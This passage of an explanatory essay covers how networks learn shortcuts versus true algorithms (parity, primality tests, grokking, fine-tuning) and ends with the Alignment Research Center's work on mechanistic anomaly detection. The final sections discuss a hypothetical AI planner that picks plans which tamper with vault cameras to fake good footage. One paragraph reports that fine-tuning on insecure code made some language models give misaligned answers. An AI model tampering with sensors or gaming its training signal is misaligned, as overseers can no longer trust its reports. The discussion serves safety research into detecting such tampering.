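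It is also unclear how networks in odd bases recognised binary endings. Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks to convert numbers between bases, and only eight reached 98 per cent accuracy, all for closely related bases such as 4 and 2. Conversion is harder than finding the last few binary digits. But when networks in odd bases had to predict only the two loop lengths, they always answered (1, 1) and stayed at 25 per cent accuracy, although they had done better on the full calculation. Charton and Narayanan suspect that this answer creates a flat region in the loss, because at least one of its two numbers is right for three quarters of inputs.

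### Intermediate steps

A developer can also change the format of the training examples by adding intermediate results, which turns one hard target into several easy ones. One example is parity, which gradient descent struggles to learn from final labels alone.

Suppose the label is the parity of 8 secret bits in a 100-bit input. A network trained on only the label has to find the right set of 8 bits among 1.9 × 10^11 possible sets. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) adds the parities of smaller groups to each training example. The parities of four pairs of secret bits come first, then those of two groups of four, and finally the parity of all eight. Each of these seven steps combines two values already in the sequence, so there are at most 5,565 pairs to choose from at each step.

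Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it receives the correct intermediate steps during training. The first step, which multiplies two secret bits written as +1 or −1, shows why this is possible:

1. The average of two bits is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they agree. A fixed function that turns 0 into −1 and both other values into +1 therefore gives their product, and the network only has to learn which two positions to average.
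2. At the start, the network averages all positions equally. Its output then depends mainly on the square of this average, which contains the product of every pair of bits, including the right pair.
3. Giving more weight to either of the two right positions strengthens the right product and lowers the loss. The products that involve other positions are uncorrelated with the label, so the gradient singles out the right two.

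If the label is instead the parity of all eight bits, no product of two bits correlates with it, so this signal disappears. However, the proof relies on a specially designed network. Kim and Suzuki built in the function that multiplies two bits, and their attention layer depends only on positions.

After training, the network has to use its own intermediate results instead of correct ones, so errors could build up. Wies and colleagues show that this buildup is limited. If the network would get every step right on an input when given correct earlier results, then its first result is correct, so its second is too, and so on to the end. The final answer can therefore be wrong only if at least one step would have failed with correct earlier results, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the steps' individual error rates. If seven steps each fail on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the final answer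 is wrong on at most 0.7 per cent.

Wies and colleagues extend this result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Their theorem concerns recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. They cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which language models added eight-digit numbers with about 35 per cent accuracy when trained on answers alone, and over 99 per cent when the training examples also included the intermediate calculations.

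The Miller–Rabin test with given bases runs in polynomial time, so the theorem covers it. But someone has to write out the steps for the training examples, which requires already knowing the stronger test. Intermediate steps help a network learn a known algorithm, but they don't explain how it might find an unknown one.

### Digit order and multiplication

The order in which a network writes its answer can supply intermediate steps without extra output. For example, 2,745 + 7,254 is 9,999, but 2,745 + 7,255 is 10,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the sum, so a network that writes the sum from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit.

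Writing from right to left avoids this. Each new digit depends on two input digits and a carry, and the carry is easy to recover from the previous position. The carry is 1 exactly when the two input digits at that position add up to more than the digit the network has just written. In 2,745 + 7,255, the last digits add up to 10 and the network writes 0, so the carry is 1.

When Bai and colleagues wrote both four-digit numbers and their product from right to left, the network trained without intermediate steps still failed to learn multiplication. The answer's fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of single digits, four that belong to that position and six that contribute through carries. These carries can be much larger than 1 and, unlike in addition, can't be worked out from the previous digit of the answer and just two input digits.

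The order in which the network learned the digits fits this explanation. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in the middle. With the extra loss for predicting the running sum, it learned every digit, starting at both ends and moving inwards.

Bai and colleagues also examined the network trained with gradually disappearing steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer then retrieved the information needed for each digit of the answer. The network trained without steps had the same two layers but never developed this arrangement.

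*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that researchers should have started by asking what multiplication requires, rather than what the transformer lacks. In a grid with one cell for each pair of digits, the products that belong to the same position lie along a diagonal, and carries only have to move to a neighbouring cell. The two accounts are compatible, since in both, someone who understands long multiplication supplies part of its structure, either through the training signal or through the layout of the input.

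### Replacing many steps with a few layers

A transformer that doesn't write out intermediate steps has too few layers to carry out a long calculation one step at a time, but it can sometimes regroup the calculation. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a machine with a few possible states that reads symbols one by one and updates its state after each. An automaton that finds the parity of a string of bits, for example, needs two states, odd and even, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

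Reading 64 bits this way takes 64 successive steps. But each symbol acts as a small table that gives a new state for every old one, and two neighbouring tables combine into one. Combining neighbours in pairs reduces 64 tables to 32, then 16, and leaves a single table after six rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a network can simulate any automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and that for a large class of automata a fixed number is enough. Parity belongs to this class because a network can count the ones in a single step and then check whether the count is odd.

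They also found that ordinary training can produce such shallow solutions, which are accurate on sequences like those in the training data but can fail on longer sequences, or when ones become more or less common. In random strings of 64 bits, for example, the number of ones lies between 16 and 48 in all but about one string in 40,000. A network can learn the right labels for those counts without learning the right label for 60. The step-by-step method works as well on 60 ones as on 30, because it never uses the count. The shallow calculation can be exact in principle, but the version a network learns is often a shortcut.

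This regrouping does not carry over directly to the Fermat test, because a table for one squaring modulo n needs an entry for every remainder, or about 10^100 entries when n has 100 digits.

### Two correct algorithms for the same sums

Architecture can also determine which of two correct algorithms a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. Many networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but used the circle in different ways.

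The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 2 is at 60 degrees and 3 is at 90, so their sum is at 150 degrees, which is 5. A network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, so adding angles requires multiplying coordinates.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 2 and 3 lies at 75 degrees. The numbers 11 and 6 also add to 5 on the clock, and their midpoint lies directly opposite, at 255 degrees. All pairs that add to 5 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. For this it needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

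Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, and the complete network made no errors.

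Zhong and colleagues tested what decides between the algorithms by varying how far the network's attention could depend on its input, from an ordinary transformer to a network that gave every position the same fixed attention. Networks with strong attention learned Clock and those with weak attention learned Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain that attention can multiply values, while the linear layers, which favour Pizza, become more capable as a network gets wider.

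The comparison includes only networks that got every held-out sum right, so it shows how sensitive learning is to design, not that either algorithm is weak. Both algorithms place numbers on the circle in the same way and differ mainly in the middle step. They give the same answers, so the training data could not have favoured one over the other. Other solutions were also possible, since only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers used circles at all.

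### The same parity data in two architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. The task was to predict the parity of an unknown half of the input bits, sometimes with a share of the labels flipped at random.

With 8,000 examples, 10,000 training steps and no flipped labels, both architectures learned the task reliably for inputs of up to 16 bits. Ten times as many examples raised the limit to 22 bits for the MLP but made the transformer worse. These are the transformer's results on 18-bit inputs:

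| Training examples | Accuracy on training examples, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new examples, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new examples, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

The transformer memorised the examples when there were few of them, and when there were many it had not fitted its training data by the end of training. Training it for ten times as many steps on 80,000 examples solved the problem. The two figures for 8,000 examples come from the same settings, so their five-point gap indicates how much results vary by chance.

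The transformers handled wrong labels better than the MLPs, which often memorised them. The MLPs did better on parities of many bits, especially with more data.

In another of Paren's experiments, five simple parities each matched the label 60 per cent of the time, and a sixth, more complex one always matched it. With 8,000 examples, neither architecture learned to use the accurate parity when it covered 10 or more bits, unless the other five were very simple. With unlimited new examples, the MLPs improved but the transformers often got worse, even after 100,000 steps. The description-length account predicts that more data will favour the accurate rule, but it assumes the learner can find that rule.

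These results do not isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and it read the bits as a sequence instead of all at once. Paren also trained the transformer with a lower learning rate and, unlike the MLPs, with weight decay and dropout, which are commonly used to discourage memorisation. These two methods may account for part of the transformer's tolerance of noise.

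## Whether further training replaces the shortcut

A network that follows a shortcut still gets training inputs wrong where the shortcut and the stronger solution disagree, so those inputs keep producing gradient. In experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Sagawa and colleagues, further training only made networks memorise these inputs. In other experiments, networks later learned the stronger solution, sometimes long after they had settled on the shortcut.

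### A shortcut that made the true rule easier to learn

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer with the parity of the largest number. This works for 3, 6, 8, 11 and 17, because the sum, 45, and the largest number, 17, are both odd. Changing the 8 to a 9 makes the sum 46 but leaves 17 as the largest number, so this is a disagreement input, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

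The researchers varied r, the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right label. Each network trained on 16,384 examples for 15,000 passes. Every 100 passes, they tested it on 2,048 new disagreement inputs, where a network following the shortcut would score zero. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right at any of these checks.

| Network | Successes, r = 0.5 | Successes, r = 0.7 | Successes, r = 0.9 |
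|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

When r is 0.5, the shortcut is no better than guessing, so these runs amount to ordinary training on the true rule. The two-layer, two-head network never learned the rule in these runs, but it succeeded in 23 runs when r was 0.9, even though only one training example in ten contradicted the shortcut. The smallest network succeeded in 10 runs when r was 0.5 and in none when r was 0.9.

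With r at 0.9, the two-layer networks learned the shortcut first, and their accuracy on disagreement inputs fell towards zero. In the successful runs, this accuracy began to recover after a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes, while accuracy on the other inputs stayed nearly perfect. The networks' attention also changed, and by the end of training the successful two-layer, two-head networks put 22 per cent of it on the largest number, compared with 62 per cent in the unsuccessful ones and 99 per cent in the one-layer, one-head networks.

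When Chou and Hoang quadrupled weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks still learned the true rule at r = 0.9. But 15 of the 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance, and only six kept the true rule.

### Whether the exceptions take over

Chou and Hoang explain these results by shortcut saturation. Once a network uses the shortcut confidently, the examples that fit it produce little gradient, while the exceptions still produce a lot. In gradient starvation, the same fading gradient stops a network from learning other features. In their account, it helps here because most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, and a network with enough layers can then learn the true rule.

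The slopes of the cross-entropy loss show how large the effect should be. A network that knows only the shortcut has the lowest loss if it gives the shortcut's answer probability r. The slope for each example is one minus the probability of its correct label, so it is 1 − r on an agreeing example and r on an exception. An exception therefore produces more gradient by a factor of

r / (1 − r)

which is 9 when r is 0.9. Chou and Hoang treat this as a minimum.

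However, this factor compares single examples, and the training data contain nine agreeing examples for every exception. The totals are therefore equal, at 0.9 × 0.1 for the agreeing examples and 0.1 × 0.9 for the exceptions. The exceptions outweigh the agreeing examples only when the factor is above 9.

By the end of training, the average ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks and 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head ones. That fits the explanation, but by then most of the successful networks had already found the true rule, so the higher ratio may be a result of their success. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not change the gradients directly to see whether the outcome changed.

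Results from a version of the task with three labels are harder to explain by saturation. The label was the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 27 of 30 runs when the shortcut was right half the time, in none when it was right a third of the time (chance level), and in 28 when it was right only 15 per cent of the time. A shortcut that is right half the time cannot justify more than about 50 per cent confidence, so the examples where it matched the label would still have produced plenty of gradient.

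Another possible explanation is that the shortcut is part of the true rule, since the largest number and the first number are both among the five in the sum. In balanced data, a partial solution does not lower the loss, as is usual with parity. When the data is unbalanced, the network can lower the loss by using one number, and then learn to use the other four. This resembles the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, and it would explain why an imbalance in either direction helps. It does not explain why one-layer networks got stuck, and Chou and Hoang did not test it.

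The benefit of imbalance also depends on how hard the true rule is. With numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks learned the parity of the sum in all ten runs at every ratio, including r = 0.5. With three labels and the largest number as the shortcut, they succeeded in at most 8 of 30 runs. The smallest network did best, succeeding in 15, so a second layer does not always help.

Chou and Hoang warn that balancing a data set can move it towards the worst ratio, though they did not try the balancing methods themselves. Sagawa and colleagues got good results by discarding most of the common examples. The difference may arise because image networks could learn the correct feature from balanced pictures, while the two-layer transformers mostly could not learn the parity of the sum from balanced numbers.

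### When the shortcut uses separate inputs

A shortcut that shares no inputs with the true rule seems to slow learning. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used labels that depended on one group of bits, and a simpler "spurious" function of other bits that agreed with the label on a share λ of examples. In one case, the label was the parity of ten bits and the shortcut was the parity of four others. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and received fresh examples throughout, so memorising them would not have helped.

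Learning the true rule generally took longer when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the true rule caused a delay. The delay changed little with the amount of agreement up to a threshold, then grew sharply. But the networks eventually learned the true rule perfectly, even when λ was 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues derive part of this delay from the slopes. After the network has learned the shortcut, the slope is 1 − λ on an agreeing example and λ on an exception. Both kinds of example favour the true rule, which is right on all of them, so the average slope towards it is

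λ × (1 − λ) + (1 − λ) × λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a useful shortcut, the network would start at even odds between the two labels, where the slope is 1/2. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient towards the true rule by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.84 when λ is 0.7, 0.36 when it is 0.9, and about 0.04 when it is 0.99.

In this calculation, the agreeing examples and the exceptions contribute equally to learning the true rule, and a stronger shortcut always reduces their total contribution. Chou and Hoang found the opposite effect on success rates, but they trained on a fixed set of examples, and their shortcut used one of the numbers in the sum. An experiment that changed one condition at a time could show which matters.

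The networks that Qiu and colleagues trained mostly learned the true rule alongside the shortcut instead of replacing it. Some neurons specialised in the bits of the shortcut and others in the bits of the true rule. When λ was high, the shortcut neurons kept their weights after the network had learned the true rule. A network with limited confidence in the true rule can still lower its average loss by relying partly on the shortcut. When λ was around 0.6, the shortcut neurons gradually faded.

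This division also affects how a developer might correct the network. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the influence of the shortcut neurons and improved accuracy on the exceptions. In a small network, however, the shortcut may occupy neurons that the true rule needs. Qiu and colleagues point out that such a network may never learn the true rule. The one-layer results of Chou and Hoang are consistent with this.

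Some correction methods train a network briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight in a second run. This worked on the parity data, where the network learned the shortcut well before the true rule. On staircase functions, the network learned parts of both at the same time. Its early errors matched the real exceptions poorly, and giving them more weight did not improve accuracy on the exceptions.

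When exceptions to the shortcut are rare, a network can also fail to learn the true rule in the time a developer would normally train it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network trained on inputs of d bits, where the label was the exclusive-or of two bits and a third bit was the shortcut. They proved that if the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, then after roughly as much training as exclusive-or alone would need, the network is right on almost every input where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on almost every exception. The theorem does not cover much longer training. When the share of exceptions stays constant, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns exclusive-or, again without losing the shortcut.

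### Grokking

A network can also change its solution after it fits every training example. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2021, a network memorises its training data and does badly on new inputs, then after much more training learns to get them right. Its training loss is already close to zero before this change, so the remaining training error cannot easily explain it.

Weight decay is one possible cause. It adds a term to the loss that grows with the sum of the squared weights:

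total loss = loss on the examples + (α/2) × the sum of all squared weights

where α sets its strength. The square root of the sum is the norm of the weights. Among solutions that fit the data, weight decay favours the one with the smallest norm.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a small model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ that learns to add from the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Suppose its weights reach (3, 0, 0), which fits the example but gives the wrong sum for most other numbers. If weight decay shrinks each weight by 1 per cent, the weights become (2.97, 0, 0) and the output falls to 2.97. Because all three inputs are 1, gradient descent corrects the error by raising each weight by 0.01, to (2.98, 0.01, 0.01). Repeating these steps moves the weights towards (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. The sum of the squared weights falls from 9 to 3 while the loss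 on the example stays close to zero.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular calculations. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with a small weight norm, and training gradually strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of inefficient ones. Grokking occurs if the network learns an inefficient memorising circuit quickly and an efficient general one slowly.

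A memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, while a general circuit stays the same. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit should therefore be more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised because they follow no general rule. As the data set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that had learned the general rule did not.

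The theory also predicted that grokking could reverse. Varma and colleagues continued training networks that had learned addition perfectly, using only a small part of the same data. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move this threshold, as the theory predicts. They also trained 200 networks on training sets near this threshold, and at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy after fitting their training data.

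### When efficiency favours the stronger solution

For shortcuts, the prediction depends on whether the training data contain inputs on which the shortcut and the correct rule disagree. Without such inputs, a network can keep the shortcut without having to memorise anything. Weight decay then favours whichever solution has the smaller norm, and more data of the same kind do not change which one that is. If the correct rule in the three-number example had been "three times the first number", weight decay would have moved the model away from it.

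If the training data includes disagreement inputs, a network that keeps the shortcut also has to memorise the exceptions. This is the same trade-off as in the description-length account, but measured by the norm instead of bits, so the stronger solution should become more efficient once there are enough exceptions. For the Fermat test, the exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which may be too rare within a limited range for this to happen. Varma and colleagues similarly point out that when the set of possible inputs is small, even the full set may not be enough to make the general circuit more efficient.

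A solution's efficiency also cannot help if the network never starts to build it. To show that their conditions were sufficient for grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits whose strength could change. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. But both circuits existed from the start, so the simulation leaves out the search that makes parity hard. They do not explain why general circuits take longer to develop in real networks.

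They also acknowledge that grokking can happen without weight decay, though more slowly, and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar preference. More recent work still gives weight decay the main role. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves, under standard assumptions about the gradients, that several common optimisers shrink the weights in the way this explanation requires.

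The evidence that weight decay removes shortcuts is much weaker. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) claim that networks stop using a shortcut when it needs a larger norm than the structured solution, and that moderate weight decay causes this. They are inconsistent about the norms, because one of their arguments assumes that the shortcut has the smaller norm. In their main experiment, CIFAR-10 photographs had a coloured border that matched the class 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy on photographs without borders was 58 to 69 per cent with weak weight decay, 55 to 58 per cent with moderate decay and 26 to 44 per cent with strong decay, so moderate decay gave no advantage over weak decay. When the border always matched the class, accuracy without it was 10.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

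### Paths between two solutions

We can also study whether training can replace a shortcut by looking at the weights between the two solutions. Suppose a model outputs u × v and the correct output is 1. The weights (u, v) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit. The midpoint of the straight line between them, (1.25, 1.25), outputs about 1.56, so the loss rises and then falls along that line. But the loss stays at zero along the curve u × v = 1, which also connects them.

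In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues looked for such paths between image networks that used different features. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position revealed the class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained without them relied on the photographs. Simple curved paths with low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths crossed a region of high loss, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match the networks as closely as possible.

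A low-loss curve shows that a network could change from one solution to the other without getting worse along the way. It does not mean that training will follow the curve, because the loss has almost no slope along it. Lubana and colleagues found the curves by training a point between two finished networks, so they already had the network at the far end.

They then took networks trained with a box in 60 per cent of the pictures and tried ordinary fine-tuning, which here meant continuing to train them on 2,500 pictures without boxes. They compared this with their own method, which pushes the network away from weights connected to the old ones by a straight path of low loss. It also encourages the network to represent pictures of the same class similarly with and without the box.

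| Evaluation pictures | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after the new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the position for the class, with a random photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The methods look equally good on pictures without boxes. The other rows show that ordinary fine-tuning left the network relying on the box, even when the photograph contradicted it. The fine-tuning data contained no boxes, and therefore no disagreement inputs, so training did not penalize the network for using the box. The new method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It also requires both kinds of picture and a developer who knows what the shortcut is.

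Ordinary fine-tuning did change the solution in some cases. A large learning rate made the network ignore the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps can also destroy useful features. Fine-tuning also worked on networks first trained on pictures in which the box always predicted the class. These networks had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so they had to learn new features to classify pictures without boxes.

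From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions use different mechanisms whenever no straight low-loss path connects them. They show this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer, but their experiments on larger networks support it.

The result of fine-tuning can also depend on the stage of pretraining at which it begins. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took language models from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely. The researchers suspect that the internal features that fine-tuning builds on can break and recover during pretraining.

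Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can replace a shortcut only if the desired mechanism is about as complex as the shortcut, because otherwise the network has to cross a region of high loss. Measured by program length, Miller–Rabin is close in complexity to the left-to-right version of the Fermat test. But the suggestion comes from the simplified case of linearly separable features, so it may not apply to primality tests.

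## Whether a model's right answers can be told from its lucky ones

If further training does not remove a shortcut, a developer might still use the model safely by recognising which inputs it answers for the wrong reason. In his post, Christiano asks whether this is always possible.

### Cameras and Carmichael numbers

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will record over the next hour. The model may predict footage of the diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted footage could end up with either. Christiano compares this to a search for primes that relies on the Fermat test:

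| | Primality | Vault |
|---|---|---|
| What the procedure checks | Whether n passes the Fermat test | Whether the cameras will show the diamond |
| Usual reason for a pass | n is prime | The diamond is in the vault |
| Rare reason for a pass | n is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the cameras |
| What a search may wrongly select | A Carmichael number | A plan that corrupts the cameras |

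A mechanism is the reason within a model's computation for a particular output. Footage from several cameras normally agrees because the cameras all film the same room, but after tampering it agrees because someone designed the fake footage to be consistent. Christiano hoped that such a difference would always appear in the computation of a model predicting the footage.

The Fermat test is his hardest case. Korselt's criterion, which identifies Carmichael numbers among the composites, also holds for every prime, but only because a prime's only prime factor is itself. The test gives the same result for primes and Carmichael numbers, and it does not check for factors.

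### The conjecture and the evidence for it

A discriminator is an efficient procedure that identifies which of two mechanisms produced an output. In 2022, ARC's preferred plan relied on the conjecture that a discriminator exists for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms.

Determinants are a case where it holds. The determinant of a 2-by-2 grid of numbers is the product of the top left and bottom right entries minus the product of the other two. It can be zero in two ways:

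| Grid (top row; bottom row) | Determinant | Why it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3; 4, 6 | 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0 | The two products cancel |
| 2, 3; 0, 0 | 2 × 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | Each product contains a zero |

We can tell them apart by replacing every non-zero entry with a new random number and recalculating. With 5, 1, 2 and 7, the first determinant becomes 5 × 7 − 1 × 2 = 33, but the second is still zero. The same method works for large grids, where listing all the products would take far too long. It randomizes only part of the original calculation, which is the kind of change Christiano hoped would strengthen the Fermat test.

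Another of his examples uses the Game of Life. A program fills a square in the middle of a large grid, runs the game for a million steps, and outputs 1 if any cell on the right edge is ever alive. When this happens, the cause is usually a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Very rarely, it is some other moving pattern, and anyone who inspects the grid can see which it was.

Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known way to tell them apart. He also thought it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without being detectable. The closest he had to a counterexample was primality, which has good tests.

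But he gave several reasons for doubt. A claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and few claims that broad are true. A calculation can also show that a structure exists without showing what it is. For example, the Fermat test can prove that a number has factors without finding any. And not having found a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody can say exactly what would count as one.

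Christiano guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A true version might be too weak if, for example, tampering did not always count as a distinct mechanism.

Whether primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test by the same mechanism depends on how "the same mechanism" is defined. One can argue that they do, because a single divisibility condition covers both. Christiano considered this possibility and hoped to find a precise definition under which it was true of the Fermat test but not of tampering. Without such a definition, anyone could dismiss a counterexample by claiming that its two mechanisms are the same.

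### Having a discriminator and being able to derive it

In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out that the conjecture could mean two different things:

- For every model, there is an efficient program that says which mechanism produced the output on a given input.
- There is an efficient method that takes any model and returns such a program.

Primality meets the first condition, because the Miller–Rabin test separates primes from Carmichael numbers. It does not meet the second, because nobody has a general method for deriving Miller–Rabin from the Fermat test. The reader argued that a developer needs the method, since knowing that a discriminator exists does not help anyone build it.

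Christiano replied that the second claim is implausible as stated, because of obfuscation. An obfuscated program gives the same outputs as the original, but its code is so scrambled that no efficient procedure can learn anything from it beyond those outputs. Suppose someone obfuscates a program that outputs 1 if condition A or condition B is true. A discriminator exists, because one can unscramble the program and check A and B separately. But no efficient method can derive this discriminator from the scrambled code alone.

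He did not regard this as a serious problem. Whoever scrambled the program had the secret key, and the scrambled program must contain that key in some form, so it takes more bits to describe than the discriminator. He argued that if gradient descent can find the scrambled program, it should also be able to find the key. He therefore proposed a weaker claim, in which the method also receives a string of advice that is no harder to learn than the model itself.

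This reply is convincing about description length but less so about training. A loss based on the program's outputs rewards finding the scrambled program, but not finding the key separately. Labelled examples of each mechanism could supply the missing signal. These are easy to produce for primality, because mathematicians can generate as many primes and Carmichael numbers as they like, but much harder to produce for the vault, because people do not recognise the worst kind of tampering.

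In his research, Christiano prioritized the claim that any two distinct mechanisms have an efficient discriminator over the claim that such a discriminator can be found. If some pair has none, no amount of advice will help. A general reason why discriminators always exist might also show how to find them.

### What would follow if the conjecture were false

One approach to AI safety is to elicit a model's latent knowledge by training it to report honestly what it knows. The developer designs a loss that is low for honest answers, but however low it is, it does not help if gradient descent cannot learn to recognise tampering. Similarly, a loss that rewards correct answers about primality is of little use if no simple and efficient primality test exists.

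Studying the inside of the network has a similar limit. It can help when a discriminator exists but no available loss rewards the network for learning it. If no efficient discriminator exists, a developer could understand every step of the calculation and still not be able to tell in a reasonable time whether a plan involves tampering. Similarly, if there were no better primality test, someone who completely understood the Fermat test still couldn't always tell in a reasonable time whether a number that passed it was prime.

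Christiano also considered methods in which AI systems debate each other or help people judge answers. If the most capable way to plan uses an opaque predictor, these methods have to rely on the same predictor. They might then fail by producing less capable systems rather than by allowing tampering. That would be safer, unless competitors used the opaque predictor anyway.

He does not say any of this is likely to happen soon. Even if some mechanisms are impossible to distinguish, he thinks the resulting problems might stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with AI systems well beyond human ability. ARC studied the question because it wanted a method that would work in the worst case.

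### A lack of knowledge that search can exploit

Another reader objected that the Fermat example shows a lack of capability rather than a failure of alignment. A model trained without Carmichael numbers has had no chance to learn about them, like a predictor that has never encountered some exotic way of interfering with cameras. Such a system could hardly plan to use a method it doesn't know about, and developers could retrain it once they found the problem.

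Christiano replied that a planner can select a plan that involves tampering without identifying the tampering. A model that runs the Fermat test correctly predicts that a Carmichael number will pass. If it checks many candidates and outputs one that passes, it can output a Carmichael number without a concept of one. Likewise, a predictor might learn physics from ordinary footage and correctly predict that a certain action will make the cameras show a diamond. A search for good footage could then select that action. He was not worried about interference that the predictor cannot predict, because a search would select it only by chance.

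The reader accepted this but doubted that a realistic predictor could resemble the Fermat test so closely. A predictor that simulates the vault step by step must track where the diamond is to work out what the cameras will record, whereas the Fermat test never represents the factors of n. Christiano agreed that a predictor with no trace of the diamond's location would be bizarre and might be possible to rule out. So the analogy may fail for predictors that model the world in detail, but nobody has shown that the most capable predictors must work that way.

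### If some mechanisms cannot be distinguished

Christiano outlined three other ways to prevent tampering. One is to make tampering harder than the intended task by installing many redundant sensors and having people and AI systems look for weaknesses in them. Developers would then have AI systems that would tamper if they could, and only the defences would stop them. Whether this approach works also depends on what the model has learned to count as a sensor reading. If the model predicts whatever ends up in a data set, changing the stored data is also tampering, and no camera can prevent it.

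A less demanding version makes the sensors just strong enough that random actions will not defeat them. Tampering then requires some part of the system to aim for it, and that part might distinguish tampering from other ways of getting good footage, even though the predictor does not. But a system that proposes actions could also learn to produce good footage without making this distinction.

The remaining approach assumes that a dangerous AI system would surely know it was tampering. Developers would need a formal definition of knowledge, a method that detects any tampering the system knows about, and a way to check that the system understands its situation well enough for the method to apply.

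### Coincidences that have a reason

In later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) started from the more basic question of whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation that someone can check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

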